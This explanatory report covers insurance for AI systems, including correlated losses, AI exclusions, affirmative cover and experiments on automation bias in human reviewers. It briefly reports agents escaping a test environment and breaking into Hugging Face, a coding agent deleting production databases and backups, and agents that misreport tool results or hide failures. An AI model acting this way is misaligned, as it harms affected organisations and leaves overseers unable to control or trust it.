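Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are connected. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total tends to differ from that average, depends heavily on how connected the losses are.

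If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3.1 million. If a single fault causes all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $99.5 million.

EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If its losses were independent, this insurer would need enough money to pay about $19 million in claims. If all the losses happened together, it would need $1 billion, and few insurers would set aside that much to earn premiums of little more than $10 million.

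If the correlation between any two customers' losses is ρ, the standard deviation of the total loss is √(1 + 999ρ) times what it would be if the losses were independent. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it from $3.1 million to $10.4 million. Selling more policies, the usual remedy, also stops working. If losses are independent, selling ten times as many policies cuts the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 10%. But if all the losses happen together, it stays at about ten times the expected loss, however many policies the insurer sells.

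Trout and colleagues say three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could reach thousands of insured companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from the same provider's error. Attackers using AI could also cause losses at many companies. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss describe a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig believes an agent carried out from start to finish without human direction. The agent got in through a known flaw and unchanged credentials, and other agents could cheaply repeat the attack on every company with the same weakness.

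Human review lowers the average loss, but it protects the insurer from a disaster only if reviewers at different companies don't miss the same errors. Suppose 1,000 insured companies each have a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. An error that occurs at every company would get past about 100 reviewers if they miss errors independently, but it could get past all 1,000 if they miss the same ones.

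| Situation | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Cost if the shared fault occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults, no reviewers | $10 million | $3.1 million | No shared fault |
| Shared fault, no reviewers | $10 million | $99.5 million | $1 billion |
| Shared fault, each reviewer misses 10% at random | $1 million | $10 million | About $100 million |
| Shared fault, all reviewers miss the same 10% | $1 million | $31.6 million | Usually nothing, but $1 billion one time in ten |

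An insurer that knew only the 90% catch rate could not distinguish the last two rows. Real reviewers probably fall between them. Although they work for different employers, many see the same output on the same vendor's screen, and an error that looks plausible to one is likely to look plausible to others. Trout and colleagues list operators' overreliance on AI among the typical risks of unreliable agents, so the operator is a possible source of claims as well as a safeguard.

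### Questions and conditions

An insurer can ask about oversight before it sells or renews a policy. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a legal briefing, says that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human oversight from systems that run with little or no intervention. It recommends asking whether a named human is accountable for each system's directives, what stops agents from accessing data they should not, which actions the company forbids them to take, and how it finds AI tools that staff use without permission. A company that answers poorly may face exclusions, restricted cover or a higher premium.

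These questions concern governance more than performance. A company could name an accountable manager who never sees the AI's output. Answers to the four questions would not show how many errors the overseer catches or whether there is time to act on them.

An answer on an insurance application can have much the same force as a written requirement. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had said that it used multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, when it mostly did not. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A company that told its insurer that a person approved every action of its AI, when nobody did, could lose its policy in the same way.

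Under English law, if a business carelessly gives a wrong answer and the insurer would have charged a higher premium had it known the truth, the insurer may reduce its payments in proportion. Suppose it charged £60,000 for a policy on an AI-controlled plant, but would have charged £100,000 had it known that nobody checked the controller. It then has to pay only 60% of each claim. If the wrong answer was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start and keep the premium.

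A condition of cover goes further, because it makes payment depend on what the customer does during the policy. For example, a policy could require an engineer to approve each change to a reactor's operating limits. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally cannot refuse to pay for a loss because the customer breached such a condition if the breach could not have made that loss more likely. A missing approval should therefore not prevent a claim for lightning damage to the plant.

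Insurers can easily check the system's records to see whether a person gave the required approval. But a recorded approval does not prove that the person reviewed carefully, so the insurer would also need to test the reviewer.

### Policies that name a pilot, master or clinician

The clearest written requirements for a human operator are older than modern AI. Many aircraft policies cover a flight only if the pilot is named in the policy or has the licences and flying hours it specifies. In many American states, the insurer can refuse a claim if anyone else was flying, even if that played no part in the crash. Insurers introduced these clauses to keep unqualified people from flying, at a time when every aircraft needed a pilot, so the clauses don't reflect a judgement about whether software could do the job.

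Marine insurers treat the crew as both a safeguard and a hazard. Under English law, a ship without a competent crew can count as unseaworthy, and the owner may lose its cover as a result. The standard London hull clauses also cover losses caused by negligence of the master, officers or crew, provided the owner took due care. If an unattended ship runs aground because its software misread a buoy, it's unclear whether anyone aboard or ashore was negligent in this sense, so the owner would want a policy that explicitly covers software errors.

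Motor insurers usually require a licensed driver, but Britain has limited what they can demand once a car drives itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer that has to compensate a crash victim cannot avoid paying by requiring in the policy that someone watch the road. It may limit its liability to the policyholder, and recover some payments from them, if they made forbidden software changes or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or otherwise, and it requires the same amount when a safety driver is aboard.

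Medical malpractice insurance covers the professional services of clinicians and hospitals, so it normally depends on a human being responsible for the care. This makes it hard to cover a tool that makes a diagnosis on its own. The developer of the eye-screening software IDx-DR dealt with this by taking out malpractice insurance itself.

### Silent cover and the 2026 exclusions

Most businesses have insurance cover for AI that neither they nor their insurers planned. A general liability policy pays when a business injures an outsider or damages their property, usually regardless of whether a forklift or a language model caused the accident. Cover that exists only because the policy does not mention AI is called silent cover.

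Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Several of them, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if insurers wrote new policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures consider these warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The estimate is best treated as rough, though few insurers would dispute that silent cover exists.

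Since January 2026, American insurers have had three standard exclusions for generative AI that they can add to their liability policies. The exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes model policy wording. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes Verisk's description of each one and describes a broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley.

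| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Physical harm it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | None; it covers harms such as defamation |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Managers' liability, professional errors, management of benefit plans | Mostly lawsuits that follow an accident |

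Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The form has no exception for output that a person has checked.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts a lifting plan for a building contractor and gets the crane's load limit wrong. The site manager approves the plan, and the load falls on a passer-by. If the contractor's general liability policy includes the exclusion CG 40 47, the insurer can still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though a human approved the plan. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's note on this form, warns that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a law firm's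 alert, expects insurers to make this argument about AI-generated instructions and recommendations. For a contractor with this exclusion, the only insurance benefit of a careful site manager is that there may be fewer accidents to pay for.

It is less clear whether the forms apply to the reactor controller and the CT tool. A controller that only sets valve positions doesn't obviously create content, but an insurer could call each setting, or a flag on a scan, a "response". Verisk's Joseph Lam gave some support to a narrower reading in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, 2025), where he said that AI had been in use for decades and that customers had singled out generative AI as presenting unique risks. American courts also tend to resolve ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that there was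 no leading case yet.

A standard American general liability policy already excludes most accidents involving cars, aircraft and ships, which other policies cover, and injuries to a company's own employees, which workers' compensation covers. The new exclusions therefore matter most when AI in a factory, on a building site or in a product injures someone other than an employee.

Berkley's exclusion is called absolute because it applies to almost any claim connected with using or developing AI. The policies it changes seldom pay for bodily injury, but they might pay if shareholders sued a chemical company's directors after an explosion. The exclusion could remove that protection if an AI controller was involved. It also applies to claims about the company's policies and procedures on AI, so it could remove cover for a claim that the board supervised the controller badly.

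Other insurers define AI differently. Gale found that Berkley's definition was broad enough to include some ordinary statistical models, while Cincinnati Financial's seemed limited to generative AI. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Two companies using the same controller could therefore be insured differently for the same accident.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. That is a good reason to doubt Artzt and deVadoss's claim that most large insurers have adopted the Verisk wording or something broader.

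### What affirmative insurers test

Some insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly lists the AI losses it pays for. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as sellers of cover for risks such as false output, copyright infringement and models that perform worse than expected.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold its aiSure policy since 2018, mainly to companies that promise customers a certain level of performance from their AI. Its analysts examine the model and its test results, estimate how likely it is to fall short and set a price. Armilla, which launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, also assesses a model first and pays if performance drops below the initial level. At the launch, its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot that went from being right 95% of the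 time to 85%. Chaucer, one of the insurers behind the policy, said it would avoid systems it judged too prone to breaking down.

Performance cover needs an agreed measure of performance and enough test cases to estimate it. It suits a CT tool because radiologists can check the tool's answers against thousands of old scans. It is a poor fit for a plant controller that might make one dangerous error in several years, since that is too few to estimate an error rate. Performance cover also does little for someone the AI injures, who would usually still have to claim under a liability policy.

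Trout and colleagues want insurers to set premiums partly from technical tests, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and to repeat the tests as systems change. They criticise annual questionnaires that rely on the customer's good faith. In one survey they cite, nearly half the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Insurers could test the human reviewer along with the model by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewer misses.

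Affirmative cover may be smaller than it looks. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a cyber policy with a $5 million limit that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once, and Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that begin with a failure at the model's provider. These exclusions keep the insurer solvent, but they leave customers without cover for the errors that are most likely when many of them share a model. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, describes affirmative AI products as early and not yet widely adopted.

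### Cyber policies after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Reuters says this incident and similar ones at other AI developers caused no reported damage but raised the question of whether a cyber policy covers an attack that nobody ordered. By late August, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their policies.

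Most of the changes Reuters found clarify how existing cover applies when AI is involved, rather than removing cover. QBE treats AI as a "risk amplifier", so a conventional cyber loss remains covered even if AI causes it. Insurers were discussing narrower exclusions for cases where a single model harms many organisations, or where an agent makes a costly decision while working as designed.

The victim of an attack by an AI agent is in a better insurance position than the company running the agent, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts. Typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible, and exclusions that would have affected Hugging Face were not widespread. The operator's own cyber policy may not pay for damage its agent does to others. Its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act, so the victim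 would have to show that the operator did less than it reasonably should have to stop the breach or limit its effects. Records of human supervision could therefore help determine whether there is a valid claim.

Supervision also matters if the insurer relies on an exclusion for intentional acts. An agent's attack on a company may look deliberate even though its operator never wanted an attack. Stewarts expects such disputes to depend partly on the human instructions and supervision behind the system.

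The number of separate events can matter as much as the cause. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions that cost $20,000 each, and the policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit for each event. If the actions count as one event, the total loss is $20 million and the insurer pays the full $5 million. If they count as 1,000 events, each loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

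Losses can also occur without a break-in. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted production databases and their backups in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine notes that a cyber policy may not be triggered when there is no intruder. A person monitoring the agent would have had almost no time to stop it. Narrower permissions or a rule that someone must approve deletions in advance would have prevented the loss.

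Chubb, a large insurer, tells risk managers in its guide that AI incidents can unfold faster than people respond. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the broker Lockton went further in November 2026, warning that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. This was a broker's forecast, not a change in any policy. If Lockton is right, the discount a company gets for having a supervisor should shrink as its agents get faster.

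Most cyber policies also exclude bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into a plant's control system and caused an explosion, the company's cyber policy might pay to restore the computers but not to compensate an injured neighbour. If the company's general liability policy excluded generative AI, it might not pay the neighbour either.

### The dispute over exclusions

Lam defends exclusions as a way to keep insurers in the market. He told Insurance Journal that an underwriter who cannot exclude an unfamiliar risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. A contractor might prefer a policy that excludes generative AI to no policy. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co describes the Verisk forms as an important step in helping insurers define, price and manage AI risk.

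Critics reply that broad exclusions leave businesses exposed when they adopt a useful technology. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policy changes that would make insurance speed up AI adoption instead of slowing it. Stewarts advises customers to resist blanket wording because it could defeat a claim whenever AI contributed to the loss. McMullin expects customers' bargaining power to restrain some insurers, while others may cover the risk for an extra premium.

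The correlation example supports exclusions for a failure that affects many customers at once. It gives much less support to excluding the contractor's crane accident, which is a local error, the kind liability insurers have always covered. A blanket exclusion treats both alike and removes a useful source of pressure, because an insurer that doesn't pay for AI accidents has little reason to ask who checks the AI. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary but warn that they widen the gap in cover.

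### Whether oversight lowers claims

Insurers have little evidence of how much human supervision reduces losses. Reuters reports that relatively little claims history exists for AI-driven losses. If human review halved the yearly claim rate from 1% to 0.5%, an insurer would need to observe about 4,700 supervised systems and as many unsupervised ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, review might not be the cause, since companies that pay for reviewers may also buy better software and set tighter limits on it. Published claims studies of driverless cars don't measure the effect of supervision, because they compare driverless cars with human drivers, not supervised AI with unsupervised AI.

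Anaesthesia shows how better records could improve safety. Since the 1980s, the American anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project has collected insurers' files on patients who came to harm. Its reviewers found that many had suffered breathing problems that better monitoring could have revealed in time. Trout and colleagues credit the project with safety measures that helped to reduce deaths and premiums. The profession's standards came to require a qualified person in the room throughout the operation and a device that continuously measures the patient's blood oxygen. Because the two requirements worked together, the fall in claims cannot show how much the person would have achieved without the device.

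## How often do people catch an AI system's errors?

In experiments, people who review an AI system's recommendations have corrected from about a fifth to more than three-fifths of its errors, well short of the nine in ten that the chemical industry assumes by default for an operator with a planned response. In most of these experiments, reviewers saw one recommendation at a time and had time to think, so the results apply more to a radiologist than to a driver. Reviewers also have to avoid overruling the system when it is right.

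### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI system is wrong at a rate p. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The final error rate consists of the errors the reviewer leaves in place and the new ones the reviewer adds:

final error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Human review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the system is wrong in a fraction p of cases, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors but wrongly changes a fraction f of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f, which is less than p only if f is below pc/(1 − p). If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer must wrongly change less than about 1% of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong 0.2% of the time, that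 limit falls to about 0.1%.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool reads 10,000 scans and gets 200 wrong. A radiologist corrects 100 of those, but also overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct readings, which adds 98 errors. The total falls from 200 to 198. The hospital then buys a better tool that gets only 20 of 10,000 scans wrong. If the radiologist corrects errors and overrides correct readings at the same rates as before, they remove 10 errors and add about 100, so the total rises from 20 to about 110.

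One kind of error may do more harm than the other. If all the first tool's errors are missed bleeds, and a needless follow-up scan does a twentieth as much harm as a missed bleed, the radiologist could override up to about 20% of the tool's correct readings before review did more harm than good. Needlessly shutting down a reactor may likewise do far less harm than an explosion.

A more suspicious reviewer tends to catch more errors but also to reject more correct outputs, so an experiment that reports only how many errors people caught can't show whether their review was worthwhile.

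### The flight simulator experiment

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

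Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted them. They guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But the aid also helped with ordinary events, so the students who had it did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

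If the aid had been wired directly to the controls, it would have handled 88 of 100 events correctly. The students reviewing it improved on that by less than one event in 100, because they corrected about 47% of its errors but failed to carry out about 6% of its correct instructions. They were busy with the joystick throughout, so a doctor with time to think might do better.

### Radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

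When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The table shows the formula applied to these averages and to the flight simulator results.

| Reviewers | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs overridden | AI alone, correct | With reviewer, correct |
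|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the simulator | 47% | 6% | 88% | 89% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 70% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 70% | 64% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 70% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the suggestions alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that these figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. The system was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The figures also compare mammograms given right suggestions with mammograms given wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

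A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared readers' performance with and without AI in a pilot study published in July 2026 and described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, which a hospital would be relying on readers to catch, the median share they found fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

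Chen's readers did better on healthy patients for whom the tool had raised a false alarm. They cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it. The tool displays a suspicion score beside each alarm, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already worried. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, far more often than a useful product would be.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

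A doctor can also read an image correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, this happened in 19.4% of the cases where trainees put a breast image in the right category despite a wrong AI estimate. They changed the patient's management to match the estimate. A hospital that audited only their image readings would have missed these errors.

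### Doctors using language models

Doctors who consult a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have to judge whole arguments instead of marks on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which some doctors received correct advice and others received advice containing deliberate errors. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, it enrolled 50 participants, who all first completed training that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Participants could choose whether to consult the model.

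The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% on average, and those who did not scored 84.9%. The published difference is 14 percentage points rather than 11.6, probably because of a statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the doctors who received them must have scored about 23 points lower than the others on the affected cases.

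KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar announcement, describes this as a drop relative to unassisted doctors. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without a model.

KAUST also mentions a trial in which diagnostic accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points, and attributes the gain to training in how to use AI. The trial appears to be *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which all 60 doctors had the training. If so, the gain probably came from access to the model, and the two trials together suggest that doctors benefit greatly from good advice but are poor at recognising bad advice.

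*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials of this kind use written cases. That study tested a voice-based assistant during simulated consultations and also found a sign of over-reliance.

### Teachers, recruiters and students

Some of the largest experiments were done outside safety-critical work. They are useful for studying why people defer to AI, but the rates they measure may not apply to a hospital or a chemical plant.

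*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers treat the same mistake differently when they think an AI made it. According to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), more than 1,300 teachers in Greece each saw a piece of student work scored five out of ten. The correct score was either eight or two, and a checklist showed which parts of the answer were right. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had.

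When the score was too low, the teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought the score came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the score was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign of competence, since their higher ratings of the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for over half of the effect. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger, more highly qualified and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score.

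Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. One group had no AI advice, another had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its system could lead them to discriminate.

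The professionals followed both systems equally often, so the warning did not stop them from following discriminatory advice. But Gaudeul and colleagues found that they followed the AI's advice only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between two applicants. The Commission's own account, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), says overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Their decisions were still not fair, because they had preferences of their own. For example, both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

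Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment at ETH Zurich in which 292 students were asked to predict other people's maths scores from short profiles. Students who could adjust a recommended estimate made it less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, which matter most for safety, than those with small ones, and they made smaller changes when they did. They may have had too little information to tell which estimates were far off. A safety reviewer with no evidence apart from the AI's output would have the same problem.

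### Rejecting good advice

People also make mistakes when they trust a good system too little. In a randomized trial published in 2024, researchers gave 50 American doctors up to an hour for six written cases, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of the possible improvement did not carry over into the doctors' decisions.

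In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own information even though the two overlapped.

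Treating overlapping evidence as independent can make a doctor too confident. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a doctor's reading of an X-ray raises the probability to 80%, or odds of four to one. The AI's estimate is also 80%. If the two assessments were independent, the doctor could multiply the odds and get 16 to one, or 94%. But if both are based on the same shadow on the image, the AI's estimate adds little and the probability is still close to 80%.

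Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. Some cases would then have no human reviewer, which many regulators and insurers would be reluctant to accept.

Reviewers who always trust their own judgement over an AI system's can make decisions less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who manage 80%. A doctor who overruled the tool at every disagreement would reduce accuracy to 80%. To improve on the tool, the doctor has to recognise when it is wrong.

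### When a person and an AI do better together

The largest syntheses of this research suggest that adding a person to an AI improves its decisions mainly when the person is better at the task than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To pool experiments that score performance differently, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

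| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as safety reviewers mostly do. Tasks in which people created something, such as text or images, showed a small gain that was not statistically significant.

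One of the included studies used the same design for several tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

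In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier synthesis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need more independent checking.

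Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. Most experiments therefore can't show whether a person improves on the AI, which a regulator who requires a reviewer needs to know. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI combination, because choosing the better of two measured scores tends to pick one that benefited from luck.

Neither synthesis weights errors by the harm they cause. A human-AI combination that makes more errors on average could still be safer if the person catches the worst ones, though the ETH students did the reverse.

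### Why reviewers miss errors

Attention is part of the explanation. An AI tool draws the eye to what it marks, and people can take the absence of a mark as a sign that there is nothing to see. Chen's readers looked slightly less at cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That drop seems too small to explain why the share of cancers they found fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can mislead, because the errors have several causes and training does not address all of them.

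Errors are harder to find when they are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists also flag images more or less readily depending on how common cancer is among the images they see. The experiments with radiologists contained many AI errors, so reviewers of a more accurate tool might catch a smaller share of its errors. They might also override fewer correct outputs, so the net effect is hard to predict.

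Fluent wrong answers are a particular worry with language models, which can present a mistaken diagnosis as confidently as a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that directly tested whether this increases automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other uses of generative AI in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Workload and time pressure matter because checking takes effort. People are more likely to defer to an answer when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Using the tool can also add work. Chen's readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no alarms and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, a difference that would add up to 15 minutes over 100 cases. Many of the doctors in these experiments had more time than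 they would in a busy clinic, so their catch rates may be higher than in practice.

### Reviewing an agent

An AI agent can make many decisions in a single task. Suppose it takes 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of a harmful error. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a reviewer catches half the errors at every step, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is 22%. If the reviewer tires of approving steps and catches only a tenth, the chance falls only to 36%.

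False rejections also accumulate. A reviewer who wrongly stops 1% of correct steps will interrupt about two tasks in five. A needless interruption may take only a few minutes, which is less serious than missing an error that permanently deletes a file. But if most interruptions are needless, the reviewer has a reason to start approving everything. Mitchell and colleagues call the loss of attention from repeated approvals "approval fatigue".

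To judge a single step, the reviewer may also need to know the agent's goal, its plan, its earlier actions and the tools it has used. Agents can produce this material faster than people can read it, and some of it may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, misreport what a tool returned or conceal failures in their reports. An early error can also make later steps wrong even if each looks reasonable on its own.

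In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced software developers took shortcuts when checking an AI agent's work. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts fail if the agent departs from its plan or if the tests don't cover the fault. The evidence comes from office work and doesn't include the share of errors that the developers caught, so applying it to an engineer who supervises an agent in a chemical plant is an extrapolation.

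## What happens to attention and skill when the operator mostly watches?

People who mostly watch a machine get worse at noticing its faults, sometimes within half an hour, and they need time to take over from it. The evidence that they also lose the skill to do the work themselves is more mixed. Airline pilots seem to keep their hand-flying better than their ability to think through a flight, and studies of doctors who use AI have had conflicting results.

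The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers of process plants who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave people whatever they cannot work out how to automate. Operators then have to do the hardest parts of the job without the daily practice that used to prepare them.

An experienced operator can change a plant's output with few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Bainbridge feared that long periods of monitoring could turn experienced operators back into novices. An operator whose skills have faded this way can't easily tell, on taking over a reactor, whether a swinging temperature comes from a fault or from their own corrections. They also take over at a bad moment,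 since a plant that needs manual control has probably gone wrong in some unusual way.

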